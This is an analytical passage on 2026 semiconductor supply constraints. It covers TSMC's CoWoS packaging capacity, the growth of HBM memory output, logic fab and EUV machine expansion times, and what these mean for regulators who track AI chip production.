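Some of the disagreement may also come from how people count capacity. In the December article, capacity grows by 50 percent a year from 2022 to reach 90,000 in 2026. That implies nearly 18,000 in 2022, which is above the estimates for the end of 2023.

People who expected new factories to weaken the packaging chokepoint were right that capacity would grow, but they underestimated demand. According to TechSpot, the industry originally expected the expansion to level off by 2026, at 100,000 to 120,000 wafers per month. TSMC will probably pass that level this year, and it is still speeding up construction. In October 2025 the company was still trying to narrow the gap between supply and demand in 2026, according to Statementdog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q3 法說會逐字稿*, a transcript of its earnings call. By June 2026 TrendForce expected the severe shortage to begin easing by 2027. In September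 AsiaAI.FYI advised chip designers to assume that packaging would remain a significant bottleneck through at least 2028.

### Why capacity was still short in July 2026

TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told analysts on 16 July that packaging was "so tight that now it limits my customers' growth". He was answering a question about Intel's competing process, EMIB-T, so he had a reason to present the loss of packaging orders as harmless. But TSMC's actions support his claim. DIGITIMES's *傳2027年CoWoS月產能至少20萬片 設備廠苦等台積訂單分配完畢* (2026) reports that crews were working around the clock on almost all of TSMC's new plants. TSMC also raised its 2026 capital budget from $52–56 billion in January to $60–64 billion in July, though Wei attributed part of the increase to higher tool prices.

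Demand has grown about as fast as capacity. At its May symposium, TSMC projected that demand for AI accelerator wafers would rise elevenfold between 2022 and 2026, or about 82 percent a year. Its CoWoS capacity is growing at just over 80 percent a year. When both grow at the same rate, an existing shortage stays the same in percentage terms but grows in wafers. For example, if customers wanted 18,000 wafers per month when TSMC could process 15,000, and both figures then rose ninefold, the shortfall would grow from 3,000 wafers per month to 27,000.

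Even this elevenfold rise may understate demand. Tom's Hardware describes it as a rise in shipments, which exclude what customers wanted but couldn't get.

Packages have also become larger, so each wafer yields fewer of them. The largest all-silicon interposer is about 2,700 square millimetres, while a 5.5-reticle package takes up about 4,700. TSMC's capacity rises about three and a half times between the end of 2024 and the end of 2026, but a customer that kept the same share and moved from the first size to the second would get only about twice as many packages. This is an extreme case, since many products use less than the maximum size, but it shows why growth in wafers per month overstates growth in finished chips. Growth in the number of packages, in turn, understates growth in computing power, because a larger package has room for more logic and memory.

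Some of the new demand comes from chips other than AI accelerators. Wei said that agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, was bringing back demand for ordinary processors (CPUs) in data centres. *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation* (Yang, 2026) reports that Morgan Stanley expects this to raise AMD's use of CoWoS in 2027 and reduce NVIDIA's share. In 2025 regulators could assume that nearly every CoWoS wafer carried accelerators. If CPUs take a growing share, regulators who count wafers will overstate accelerator output unless TSMC also reports what it packaged.

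In April, TrendForce's *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race* (2026) found that the shortage had also spread to production equipment, substrates and packaging materials. Wei mentioned a shortage of testers, the machines that check finished chips, because some new products need more testing. TSMC spends 10 to 20 percent of its capital budget on packaging, testing, mask making and other items combined, or about $6 billion to $13 billion in 2026. Wei said the company moves money to whichever tools are the bottleneck at the time. That flexibility helps explain how TSMC can expand packaging so quickly, but it also makes the budget a poor guide to how much CoWoS capacity is coming.

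In March, Chiam and colleagues judged packaging tight but easing. Four months later, Wei described it as a limit on his customers. The most likely explanation is that orders jumped again. According to TrendForce's *TSMC Equipment Demand Reportedly Jumps 90% in Just Over Half a Year* (2026), TSMC's co-chief operating officer, Cliff Hou, said that the company's demand for equipment was 1.9 times as high in July as at the end of 2025, and that he had not seen such a pace in 30 years. His figure covers all of TSMC's equipment, so it doesn't show how much of the increase was for packaging.

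Estimates of the shortage depend on whose demand figures one believes. Wei joked that every customer tells him the truth about its needs, but that the truths don't add up to the truth. TSMC therefore discounts the requests and checks the progress of customers' data centres to make sure chips won't sit in storage. Adding up what NVIDIA, AMD and the cloud companies say they want overstates demand.

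### Overflow to other packaging companies

Packaging work that exceeds TSMC's capacity has been going to OSATs and to a few chipmakers with packaging lines. Chen and Chen reported in December 2025 that the shortage and NVIDIA's requirements were both pushing orders towards OSATs, and that TSMC's rivals had raised their CoWoS plans for 2026 (*TSMC's CoPoS equipment set for mid-2026; overseas suppliers shake up Taiwan firms*). The research firm IDC names ASE as a main beneficiary, and AsiaAI.FYI adds Amkor and the Taiwanese foundry UMC. IDC analyst Zeng (2026) expects the OSAT industry to grow 15 percent in 2026, partly because of this work.

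Investors quoted by TrendForce expect OSAT partners to add 50,000 to 60,000 wafers per month of capacity in 2026, alongside TSMC's 120,000 to 140,000. On those figures, the partners would have 26 to 33 percent of the total, up from almost none in 2025.

This may overstate the change. TSMC can place the chips on the interposer and have an OSAT attach the interposer to its substrate. If some of the OSAT capacity covers only that second step, adding it to TSMC's capacity would count the same packages twice. New lines at less experienced companies may also run well below their stated capacity at first. But even half the forecast capacity would leave TSMC with about 83 percent of the market.

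Packaging could therefore become less concentrated while it is still scarce, partly because of the scarcity. TSMC has little reason to resist. Wei said he welcomed the alternatives, since logic wafers are most of TSMC's business and it sells more of them if customers can have them packaged elsewhere. A rule that covered only TSMC's packaging would have applied to almost every AI accelerator in 2025, but it could miss a substantial share of them by the end of 2026. Regulators could reduce this gap by having TSMC report where it sends its logic wafers, because its fabs still make most of the dies in these packages.

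The location of packaging plants is changing more slowly. All eleven of TSMC's working packaging plants in June 2026 were in Taiwan. The company expected to start work on its first packaging plant in Arizona during 2026. If that plant takes as long as Chiayi did, it would be running around the end of 2028. Until then, inspectors would need only Taiwan's permission to see TSMC's CoWoS lines, though some of the OSATs' lines may be elsewhere.

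### Whether the gap is closing

The most optimistic recent estimate, which TrendForce reported in June, is that the gap between supply and demand will fall from about 20 percent to about 10 percent by the end of 2026. If the 10 percent is a share of demand, and TSMC and its partners together have capacity for 185,000 wafers per month, customers would still be short by about 20,000 wafers per month. That is more than TSMC's capacity at the end of 2023.

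Later reports don't show the gap narrowing. In July Wei called the packaging gap "bigger" but gave no number. Chen found CoWoS still in short supply in September. In late October Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* reported that capacity was strained and that tool deliveries were taking up to eight months. TSMC has not confirmed the 20% price increase, which would add only about $220 to the cost of making a B200, based on Epoch AI's figures.

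The packaging shortage could still ease somewhat in 2027. TSMC plans to add at least 70,000 wafers per month that year, more than it has ever added in one year, and its partners are expanding too. But the relief may be brief, as it was in 2025. In 2028, TSMC plans to begin making packages of 14 reticles with 20 stacks of HBM. Each takes up about two and a half times as much of a wafer as today's largest package, while capacity is only due to double between the end of 2026 and 2028. A customer that kept the same share of capacity and moved all its production to the new size would get about a fifth fewer packages.

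## How fast high-bandwidth memory output grows

The packages TSMC plans to make in 2028 will each need 20 stacks of HBM, and memory makers are expanding more slowly than TSMC. Micron expects the industry's DRAM shipments, measured in bits, to grow by a little over 20 percent a year in 2027 and 2028, according to Evertiq's *Memory boom* (2026). TSMC aims to expand its CoWoS capacity by at least 54 percent in 2027. HBM output can grow faster than total DRAM output for a few years because memory makers can move wafers to it from ordinary DRAM. Moving wafers gets harder as HBM's share rises, and many of the new fabs will add little output before 2028.

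### DRAM wafers and stacking lines

To make more HBM, a company needs more DRAM wafers and more lines to stack the dies. The wafers come from fabs with large clean rooms. The newest kinds of DRAM also need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which prints the finest patterns on machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. *AI Has a Memory Problem*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says a new memory fab costs $15–20 billion and typically takes several years to start up. Micron installed the first EUV tool at its Japanese fab in the summer of 2025, according to AllMind's *MU Q4 2025 Earnings Call*.

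Stacking is a kind of packaging, and a company can add lines for it fairly quickly where it has floor space, but a new building takes as long as one for CoWoS. Samsung's target for production at its Onyang HBM expansion is 2029, 27 to 38 months after the ground-breaking (Wang, 2026, *Samsung to break ground on Onyang HBM expansion in October*), compared with up to 25 months for TSMC's Chiayi plant. Seok (2026), reporting on Samsung's April earnings call, notes that HBM makers need more time to add stacking lines even after they have expanded DRAM capacity. Samsung therefore negotiates HBM sales a year ahead, but ordinary DRAM sales every quarter.

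DRAM dies are probably scarcer than stacking capacity at present. Some large customers want to replace twelve-layer HBM stacks with eight-layer ones. SK Hynix explained on its October earnings call that these customers want more stacks from the same amount of memory, according to the translated transcript in 董 (2026), *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*. A maker can build ten twelve-layer stacks or fifteen eight-layer ones from 120 DRAM dies. The eight-layer stacks need 50% more base dies and more back-end work, so customers would have little reason to ask for them if stacking were the tighter limit. The evidence isn't conclusive, because shorter stacks are also easier to make and SK Hynix was reassuring investors about its sales.

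The extra base dies come from logic fabs. Samsung makes its HBM4 base dies on its own 4-nanometre process, and it expects demand for all its processes of 8 nanometres and below to exceed capacity in 2027, according to 권 (2026), in *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 완판…메모리 장기계약 10곳 추가 협상"*. HBM therefore competes for some of the same kind of capacity as the processors that use it.

### Taking wafers from ordinary DRAM

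Memory makers can raise HBM output without a new fab because the same production lines make both HBM and ordinary memory (Jishnu and Ansari, 2026, *AI memory boom squeezes legacy DRAM supply, pushing prices higher*). Doing so greatly reduces the output of ordinary memory, because HBM needs about three times as much wafer capacity per gigabyte.

Suppose the industry makes 100 DRAM wafers and uses 20 of them for HBM. In the table, one unit of memory is the amount that one wafer of ordinary DRAM holds.

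| Wafers for HBM | Wafers for ordinary DRAM | HBM supply | Ordinary supply | Total supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 6.7 | 80 | 86.7 |
| 40 | 60 | 13.3 | 60 | 73.3 |
| 80 | 20 | 26.7 | 20 | 46.7 |

Without more wafers, doubling HBM output reduces the supply of ordinary DRAM by a quarter. A second doubling reduces the remaining supply by two thirds, and a third doubling is impossible.

New capacity lets HBM grow without cuts to ordinary DRAM. If total wafer capacity grew by 22 percent a year and ordinary DRAM stayed flat, HBM could take all the growth and rise by 110 percent in the first year, 64 percent in the second and 48 percent in the third. The rate would keep falling towards 22 percent as HBM took up most of the capacity. If ordinary DRAM had to grow by 15 percent a year, HBM could rise by only 50 percent in the first year.

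The ratio of three is also rising. S&P Global (2026) reports that Micron puts it at more than three and expects it to rise with each generation. Dafinchi's *MU (2025 - Q3)*, a machine-made summary of a Micron earnings call, reports that it is moving towards four for HBM4. At four, the 20 wafers in the example would yield 5 units of HBM instead of 6.7, and the industry would need almost 27 wafers to keep output the same. Samsung expects larger dies and additional metal wiring to limit output of the next two generations, HBM4E and HBM5. Better yields raise output, and SK Hynix says its HBM4 yields are above plan.

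Prices also limit the shift. At a ratio of three, HBM has to sell for three times as much per gigabyte as ordinary DRAM to earn the same revenue from a wafer, before counting the cost of stacking. Jishnu and Ansari cite analysts' forecasts that Samsung's price for ordinary DRAM would rise from $0.36 to $0.79 in 2026. If those prices are per gigabit, as their level suggests, HBM had to sell for about $8.60 per gigabyte in 2025 and about $19 in 2026 to match ordinary DRAM's revenue per wafer. At Epoch AI's working price of $15, a wafer would have earned more as HBM in 2025 and more as ordinary DRAM in 2026. Seok reported in April that ordinary DRAM had become more profitable than HBM. SK Hynix and Samsung both expect their 2027 contracts to narrow the gap.

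Much of the ordinary DRAM goes to AI data centres anyway. SK Hynix shipped over 40 percent more server memory in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second. CSIS's *The United States’ Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch* cites estimates that data centres will take 50 to 70 percent of the memory chips made in 2026, leaving the rest for phones, PCs, cars and everything else. In response, nine US industry associations have asked the Treasury and Commerce secretaries to act, and consumer-electronics groups want existing capacity distributed to companies that serve consumers. The three memory makers oppose intervention. If the government agreed to the request, it would slow HBM growth, possibly without intending to.

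Makers can also get more memory from each wafer by shrinking the circuits. *Memory Mania* (Patel, Wang and Xie, 2026) calculates that Samsung's newest DRAM process yields about 70 percent more bits per wafer than one two generations older, if the share of working dies is the same. But DRAM density has only about doubled in the past decade, after growing roughly a hundredfold per decade at its peak. SK Hynix told investors in October that shrinking was adding less and less output and that it therefore needed more clean-room space.

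### Yield and customer approval

HBM that has left the factory doesn't count as supply until a chip designer has accepted it. NVIDIA and other buyers test each new type of memory with their processors.

Samsung lost more than a year at this stage. It announced a twelve-layer HBM3E stack in February 2024, but reports that the stack had passed NVIDIA's tests came 19 months later, in September 2025. Samsung was the world's largest memory maker for most of that time, yet it had less than a fifth of the HBM market in the second quarter of 2025. An estimate based on its number of fabs and stacking lines would have greatly overstated how much it could sell to NVIDIA.

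The move to HBM4 went better for Samsung, which began mass shipments in February 2026. By the third quarter, HBM4 made up 60 percent of its HBM revenue. Micron began shipping HBM4 for NVIDIA's Rubin generation in March and was increasing output about twice as fast as it had with twelve-layer HBM3E, according to S&P Global.

SK Hynix, the market leader, took longer. It had its HBM4 production system ready in September 2025 and planned to ship by the end of that year, according to The Korea Times' *SK hynix's memory chips sold out through next year upon strong demand* (2025). The company says full mass production and shipment began only in the third quarter of 2026. The research firm Bernstein estimates that Samsung overtook SK Hynix in HBM revenue that quarter, according to 권 and 박's *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"* (2026).

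Samsung's next product, HBM4E, seems to be moving faster still. Samsung planned to send out the first samples in the second quarter of 2026 and plans mass production in the first half of 2027. NVIDIA approved the product in early October, according to a headline on *Rekordbevételt ért el a Samsung 2026 harmadik negyedévében* (2026), a report by the Hungarian hardware site HardverFokusz.hu. Approval would then have come within about six months of the samples, compared with 19 months between announcement and approval for HBM3E. A regulator therefore can't treat approval as a fixed delay, and the risk returns with each new generation.

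### The main projects

SK Hynix's M15X fab, beside an existing plant in Cheongju, is the best recent example of a fab built for HBM. In October 2024 the company told investors that the fab would add DRAM output from 2026, according to Asia Business Daily's *SK Hynix "Increased Infrastructure Investment Next Year"*. Asia Business Daily's *SK Hynix: "HBM Supply Shortage to Continue Through 2027"* reports that the company opened the fab early, after two years of construction, and moved in the first tools in October 2025. SK Hynix expects full capacity by the end of 2026, about 14 months after the first tools arrived and a little over three years after construction began.

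The other dates below come from the companies, except those for Samsung's two projects, which come from press reports.

| Project | What it adds | Start, building or tools | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix M15X | DRAM for HBM | Tools from October 2025 | From 2026, full by the end of the year |
| SK Hynix Yongin, first phase | DRAM | Clean rooms open in stages | Full-scale operation in 2027 |
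| Samsung P5, first line | Memory | Tools from second quarter of 2027 | Full around mid-2028, if it matches M15X |
| Samsung Onyang | HBM | Ground-breaking in October 2026 | 2029 |
| Micron Idaho, first fab (ID1) | DRAM | Under construction in 2025 | First wafers in mid-2027 |
| Micron Idaho, second fab (ID2) | DRAM | Design under way in September 2025 | First wafers in late 2028 |
| Micron Japan expansion | DRAM | | Second half of 2028 |
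| Micron New York, first fab | DRAM | Environmental study in 2025 | 2030 |

Some of these dates are now earlier. In September 2025 Micron expected its first Idaho wafers in the second half of 2027. By December it had moved the date up to mid-2027, according to MarketBeat (2025), and it still gave that date in October 2026. 东方财富网's *抢抓AI存储需求！三星加快建设P5晶圆厂 设备进厂提前至明年Q2* (2026) cites Korean reports that Samsung has brought forward the arrival of tools at P5. But a fab takes time to increase output after its first wafers. SK Hynix expects full-scale operation at Yongin in 2027, while a DIGITIMES report says the site will add to DRAM supply from 2028.

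M15X took about as long to go from the start of construction to full output as a new CoWoS plant, if Chiayi also needs a year to reach full volume. The larger difference is that TSMC can often skip construction by adding lines in existing buildings, while memory makers have fewer such buildings left. To find room, Micron made an agreement with the Taiwanese chipmaker Powerchip for additional DRAM capacity, much as TSMC bought an old LCD plant. Micron is also using existing clean rooms in Taiwan while it builds in the United States.

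SK Hynix is trying to shorten the time its future expansions take. It is building the shells of Yongin and another Cheongju fab, M17, ahead of schedule, but will open the clean rooms in stages and bring in tools according to demand. A company with an empty shell could go from a decision to full output much faster than M15X's three years. M15X needed 14 months after its first tools arrived, so such a company might need about that long, plus the time to prepare the clean room and get the tools. A regulator that relied on the construction time of earlier fabs would overestimate how much warning it would get before output grew.

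Stacking plants are being built in more places than the DRAM fabs they depend on. SK Hynix is preparing an advanced packaging plant in Indiana, according to TrendForce, and Micron expects its Singapore plant for assembling and testing HBM to contribute from 2027, but neither plant adds DRAM wafers. Micron's *Fiscal Q3 2025 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025) put DRAM production ahead of HBM packaging in the United States, with packaging to follow once the company has enough DRAM production. Micron currently makes less than 2 percent of its memory in the United States, so inspectors checking its wafers would also need access to Taiwan and Japan.

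### What customers' money can buy

Chip buyers are helping to pay for the expansion. Micron has signed 26 multi-year agreements that oblige customers to pay for agreed quantities even if they don't take them. These customers have committed $32 billion, mostly in cash deposits. SK Hynix's five-year agreements with 14 customers, also backed by deposits, cover more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028. Samsung has agreements with ten large customers and is negotiating with ten more. It aims to have 60 to 70 percent of its 2030 capacity under long-term contracts.

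Customer deposits can finance production lines and the EUV tools in them, but suppliers aren't short of money. SK Hynix plans to spend at least 40 trillion won (about $30 billion) on capacity in 2026 and to return 100 trillion won to shareholders, according to *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says* (Ganglani, 2026). With that much spare cash, it could buy more tools without its customers' help. A deposit mainly gets the customer a place in the queue. It also gives the supplier some assurance that the demand is real, which may make it willing to build a fab it would otherwise have postponed.

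That assurance has limits. Micron expects the agreements to bring in more than 35 percent of its revenue through 2030. If its annual revenue stayed at the $133 billion of its 2026 fiscal year, 35 percent of revenue over the next four years would be about $186 billion, nearly six times the customers' financial commitments. Revenue beyond those commitments depends on customers honouring their contracts in a downturn. SK Hynix's agreements also let prices move with the market within an agreed range.

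### A shortage until 2028 or 2030

SK Hynix told investors in October 2026 that demand for memory would exceed supply through 2030. According to Evertiq's *SK hynix expects memory shortage to last through 2030* (2026), the company attributes this to the technical difficulty of the newest processes and the long time it takes to build fabs. It counts its DRAM and HBM as effectively sold out through 2029, including orders still under negotiation. It also says customers are asking for more than twice what it can supply. Micron's chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, said he could not see when supply and demand would return to balance.

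Others expect relief sooner. Intel's chief executive said earlier in the year that there would be none until 2028. In July, *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand* (Wang, 2026) described investors' worry that record spending on AI data centres could end in an oversupply of DRAM. Samsung, which sells as much memory as anyone, commits only to a tight market in 2028, citing market researchers.

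So there is little dispute about 2027. All three suppliers have already agreed terms for most or all of their 2027 HBM. The disagreement is about 2028 to 2030, when the outcome depends heavily on how much of the demand is real. If customers want twice the present supply, and demand then stops growing while supply rises by 22 percent a year, supply will catch up after three and a half years, in the spring of 2030. If a third of the requests are duplicates or precautionary orders, then on the same assumptions it will catch up in about a year and a half, in the spring of 2028. If demand keeps growing faster than supply, supply will never catch up. SK Hynix cites a forecast that the market for AI data-centre infrastructure will grow by about 40 percent a year until 2030.

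The calculation is crude, since HBM supply can grow faster than DRAM supply for a time. Still, it shows that a glut could occur in 2028 without exceptionally fast construction, but only if customers have overstated their needs or AI spending stalls just as Yongin, P5 and the Idaho fabs add output.

Memory makers have an interest in predicting a long shortage, because a buyer who believes in one will sign a five-year contract and pay a deposit. They have also kept extending their forecasts. In October 2025 SK Hynix expected HBM to be tight "even in 2027", and a year later it was talking about 2030. Micron's forecast moved from beyond 2026 in December 2025 to beyond 2027 in June 2026, according to Fortune (2026). But supply has so far stayed short, as the sellers predicted, and their earlier forecasts look too cautious.

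Memory makers' investment plans are better evidence of what they expect than their forecasts. SK Hynix has tied the clean rooms and equipment for its new factory shells to demand. If it were certain of a shortage through 2030, it would have little reason to wait. Waiting is sensible protection against a glut, which the company says is unlikely. It also makes a glut less likely, because the company can stop partway.

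The history of memory booms supports those who doubt that the shortage will last. Patel, Wang and Xie find that earlier booms tended to peak and turn within one or two years, because high profits led every maker to expand at once. After the PC boom of 1993, companies announced about 50 fab projects in 1995 and 1996, and prices fell by more than 60 percent. During the pandemic, buyers placed double and triple orders that suppliers could not distinguish from real demand. Makers have also tended to keep moving to denser processes in downturns, so supply kept growing after demand weakened.

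Share prices usually fell before profits did in those cycles. When SK Hynix reported a record quarterly profit, its shares had fallen by just over half from their mid-2026 peak. Ganglani attributes the fall to fears of slower AI spending, including delays in building data centres. The Bank of Korea estimated in October that South Korean exports could fall as much as $100 billion short of earlier forecasts if large US technology companies cut their investment.

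Patel, Wang and Xie nevertheless expect this boom to be larger and longer than earlier ones. The number of significant DRAM makers has fallen from about 20 in the mid-1990s to three or four now, which makes a race to overbuild less likely. *SK Hynix's record quarter shows AI demand turning memory into a contracted, supply-limited business* (Hsiao, 2026) argues that contracts are replacing the old pattern, at least for now. According to Borecraft's *SK hynix CEO says the memory shortage runs through the end* (2026), SK Hynix's chief executive, Kwak Noh-Jung, argued at Purdue University in August that memory designed for one customer is less prone to a general glut than a standard product. But a customized stack is harder to sell to someone else if the customer cancels.

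Planners can reasonably assume that HBM will stay scarce through 2027. Whether it will still be scarce in 2029 is less certain because that depends on AI spending, and policymakers writing a rule that works only if HBM is scarce should not take the sellers' word that it will be.

The end of the shortage would not by itself bring in new suppliers. The DRAM industry became so concentrated because earlier busts drove companies out. A glut in 2028 could therefore leave HBM plentiful but still made by only three firms. Chinese producers are the main exception, since the state may support them through losses that would bankrupt a private company.

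### Whether HBM behaves like packaging or like a fab

While DRAM is in short supply, HBM output is limited mainly by fab capacity. The industry's clean-room space limits total DRAM output, and outsiders can see most additions to it two or three years ahead. Within that limit, HBM's share can change from one annual contract round to the next. A forecast based only on new fabs will therefore underestimate how fast HBM output can grow in a single year. Manufacturers can convert other DRAM capacity to HBM, but extrapolating from a year of such conversion will overestimate growth in the years that follow.

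In a DRAM glut, HBM output would grow more like packaging output. Makers would have idle DRAM capacity, so growth would depend on how fast they could add stacking lines and get the stacks approved. They could expand HBM output sharply without building new fabs if their existing ones could make the DRAM dies it needs. A limit on new DRAM fabs would then do little to restrain HBM, but a limit on the stacks themselves would still work.

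## How packaging and memory compare with fabs and lithography tools

TSMC takes two to three years to build a leading-edge logic fab and another one to two to bring it to full volume, but it can add a CoWoS packaging line in an existing building in 12 to 18 months. ASML plans to raise its output of EUV lithography machines by 30 percent in 2027, while TSMC is expanding CoWoS by about 86 percent this year. These figures support the usual ranking, in which packaging expands fastest and fabs and lithography tools slowest. HBM has no fixed place in this ranking because its growth depends on how much other DRAM capacity memory makers convert. TSMC's newest logic process also looks like an exception, since the company expects capacity for that process to grow by 70 percent a year until 2028.

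### How long a logic fab takes

C.C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, gave the fab times in the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). He was answering a question about Terafab, Elon Musk's plan to make his own chips, so he had a reason to stress how hard the business is. But TSMC's second Arizona fab, the best documented of its current projects, is consistent with what he said.

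TSMC had finished that building by January 2026, according to its *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). Tools were due to start arriving in the second half of the year. In October the company brought the start of volume production forward slightly, to the third quarter of 2027, as 张 reports. Even on the faster schedule, TSMC needs at least about 18 months to go from finished building to volume production, including 9 to 15 months after the first tools arrive. The entire AP8 packaging plant project took 16 to 22 months.

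| TSMC fab | Progress | Volume production |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona, second fab (3 nm) | Building finished by January 2026, tools from the second half of 2026 | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Arizona, third fab (2 nm) | Under construction in January 2026 | Later this decade |
| Tainan, new fab (3 nm) | In TSMC's plans by April 2026 | First half of 2027 |
| Tainan, additional fab (3 nm) | Announced in October 2026 | First half of 2028 |
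| Kumamoto, second fab (3 nm) | Under construction in January 2025 | 2028 |

TSMC announced the additional Tainan fab at most 21 months before the planned start of production, which is less than Wei's two-year minimum for construction alone. The company probably began some of the work before the announcement or is using a site it had already prepared. Anyone who relies on announcements will therefore get less warning of new capacity than construction times suggest.

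TSMC's fab in Kumamoto, Japan, is taking at least three years. Tom's Hardware reports that construction stalled and that TSMC switched the fab from 7-nanometre-class to 3-nanometre processes, so part of that time is due to a change of plan.

A process that has yet to be developed takes even longer. In July TSMC said it takes five to seven years to develop one, build the capacity and reach high volume. The company also starts its newest processes in Taiwan, where production teams can work closely with research and development teams, so Arizona and Japan get them later.

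TSMC can add capacity faster by working on more fabs at once, without shortening any of these steps. In 2025 and 2026 it has been building or converting nine phases (modules of a large site) a year, up from an average of four. TrendForce counts packaging plants among the nine, so the extra construction isn't all for logic. If a logic phase takes four years from ground-breaking to full volume, those begun in 2026 won't reach full volume until 2030.

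TSMC does not expect the fabs now under way to end the shortage soon. 박 (2026), in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박[종합]*, reports that the company expects supply to be tighter in 2027 than in 2026. In July an analyst suggested to Wei that demand for 3-nanometre and newer processes was 30 to 50 percent above supply. Wei gave no number but called the gap "very big".

### How many EUV machines ASML can make

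Leading-edge logic and new DRAM both need EUV machines. ASML (2026) put its capacity for standard "low-NA" EUV machines at about 65 in 2026. It plans to add 30 percent for 2027 and is looking into another 30 percent for 2028. That would raise capacity to about 85 machines in 2027 and to between 104 and 110 in 2028, depending on whether the second increase is measured from the 2026 or the 2027 level. ASML also makes a newer high-NA type that prints finer patterns, but TSMC doesn't plan to use it until 2030, so the low-NA figure is the relevant one for most AI chips made before then.

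ASML set this target after its customers had raised theirs. In January, ASML (2026) reported record orders and a marked increase in customers' medium-term capacity plans. By October, ASML's own planned capacity was no longer enough to fully meet demand in 2027 or 2028, and the company was looking for ways to expand further, according to Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026). Gore-Langton's *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans* (2026) reports that customers keep raising their forecasts of how many machines they will need.

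ASML also depends on specialised suppliers that it can't easily replace. Zeiss, a German optics company, makes the mirrors that focus the light, and Trumpf, a German laser company, makes the lasers that power the light source. Both have to expand for ASML to make more machines. ASML's results don't show which part limits its output, so it isn't certain that the part comes from either company.

The 30 percent growth in ASML's output is not directly comparable with the growth of CoWoS, because ASML's 65 machines are one year's additions, whereas the CoWoS figures measure all the capacity TSMC has in place. If chipmakers already had 300 EUV machines, adding 65, 85 and 110 in successive years would increase the installed number by 22, 23 and 24 percent, even though ASML was shipping about 30 percent more each year. ASML is also expanding upgrades to installed machines, which could add some further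 output.

New machines also take time to affect chip supply. If other fabs need about as long as the one in Arizona to install tools and start production, most of the machines ASML ships in 2028 will not raise chip output until 2029.

CoWoS lines don't need EUV machines, because the wiring on an interposer is much coarser than the patterns EUV prints. This is one reason TSMC can expand packaging faster than logic. HBM depends on EUV through its DRAM dies, so memory makers and logic fabs compete for the same machines. A delay at ASML would slow logic and HBM but not packaging.

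### The four compared

Doubling times make growth rates easier to compare. If capacity grows by a fraction g each year, the number of years it takes to double is

T = ln 2 / ln(1 + g)

At 80 percent annual growth, the doubling time is 0.693 divided by 0.588, or about 1.2 years. At 25 percent it is 3.1 years, and at 7 percent about ten. The shortcut of dividing 70 by the percentage works only for slow growth; at 80 percent it gives 0.9 years, about a quarter too short.

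| | CoWoS packaging | HBM | Leading-edge logic fabs | EUV machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expansion time | 12–18 months in an existing building, about 2 years in a new one | Within about a year by converting DRAM capacity, about 3 years to full output from a new fab | 2–3 years to build, 1–2 more to full volume | 1–2 years for 30% more output |
| Yearly growth | 86% (2026 forecast) | 94% by value (2025); just over 20% for all DRAM (2027–2028 forecast) | 25% (3 nm and 5 nm, 2022–2027) | 30% (planned for 2027) |
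| Doubling time | 1.1 years | 1 year; over 3.5 years for all DRAM | 3.1 years | 2.6 years |
| Cost of capacity | About $155 million per 1,000 wafers per month | $15–20 billion per new DRAM fab | About $390 million per 1,000 wafers per month | Well above €75 million per machine |
| Suppliers | TSMC, with partners gaining share | Three | TSMC about 90%, then Samsung and Intel | One |
| Time for a new entrant to catch up | About 3 years for experienced packaging firms | More than 3–4 years for China's CXMT | More than 5–7 years | No example |

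TSMC doesn't publish the cost of a unit of packaging or logic capacity. The table estimates each cost by dividing part of TSMC's 2026 capital budget by the capacity it is expected to add that year. Advanced processes get about $46.5 billion, using the midpoints of TSMC's ranges, and combined 2-nanometre and 3-nanometre capacity should rise by about 120,000 wafers per month. Packaging, testing, mask making and other items get about $9.3 billion, and CoWoS capacity should rise by about 60,000 wafers per month.

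Both results are probably too high, since much of the 2026 budget pays for capacity that will open later. The ratio between them is more reliable. Logic capacity costs about 2.5 times as much per wafer as packaging capacity. The ratio could be from 1.75 to 4, depending on where TSMC's spending falls within its ranges, and is probably towards the upper end because the packaging budget also covers testers and masks. The ratio is also likely to rise. TSMC said in January that 2-nanometre capacity costs substantially more to build than 3-nanometre capacity, and that its successor, A14, will cost even more.

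In the first half of 2026, ASML sold 170 new and used lithography machines of all types for about €12.8 billion, or roughly €75 million each. EUV machines are the most expensive it makes, so this average is a lower limit on their price.

The catch-up times are the least certain part of the table. For packaging, the three years run from the 2023 shortage to the end of 2026, when TSMC's partners, with TSMC's approval, may have a quarter to a third of CoWoS-type capacity. For HBM, the figure is AI Frontiers' estimate of how many years CXMT is behind the leaders. CXMT would need longer than that to catch up unless the leaders stopped improving.

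TSMC itself needs five to seven years for a new logic process, and it starts from the lead. Samsung has large profits from memory and Intel has US government support, yet neither has caught up. Terafab tests whether a newcomer with enough money can do better. By October TSMC was discussing whether it could use Terafab's capacity, and Wei insisted that TSMC would have to run any such plant. The talks may not produce a deal, but they suggest that even a very rich newcomer may prefer to work with an established manufacturer.

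### The hardest case: TSMC's 2-nanometre process

TSMC expects capacity for its 2-nanometre process and A16, a variant that delivers power from the back of the chip, to grow by 70 percent a year from 2026 to 2028. It gives a growth rate of more than 80 percent a year for CoWoS, its advanced packaging, but that figure covers 2022 to 2027. If CoWoS capacity rises from 130,000 wafers per month at the end of 2026 to the planned 260,000 at the end of 2028, it will grow by only 41 percent a year. TSMC's newest logic process would then be growing much faster than its packaging.

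Much of this growth comes from the small starting point, because every new process begins at zero and so shows very high percentage growth in its first few years. TrendForce's *TSMC 3nm Monthly Capacity May Hit 180K Wafers by 2026* (2026) puts 2-nanometre capacity at 30,000 to 40,000 wafers per month at the end of 2025 and nearly 100,000 at the end of 2026. Capacity almost triples, but the increase of about 65,000 wafers per month is little more than half of the 3-nanometre capacity TSMC already had.

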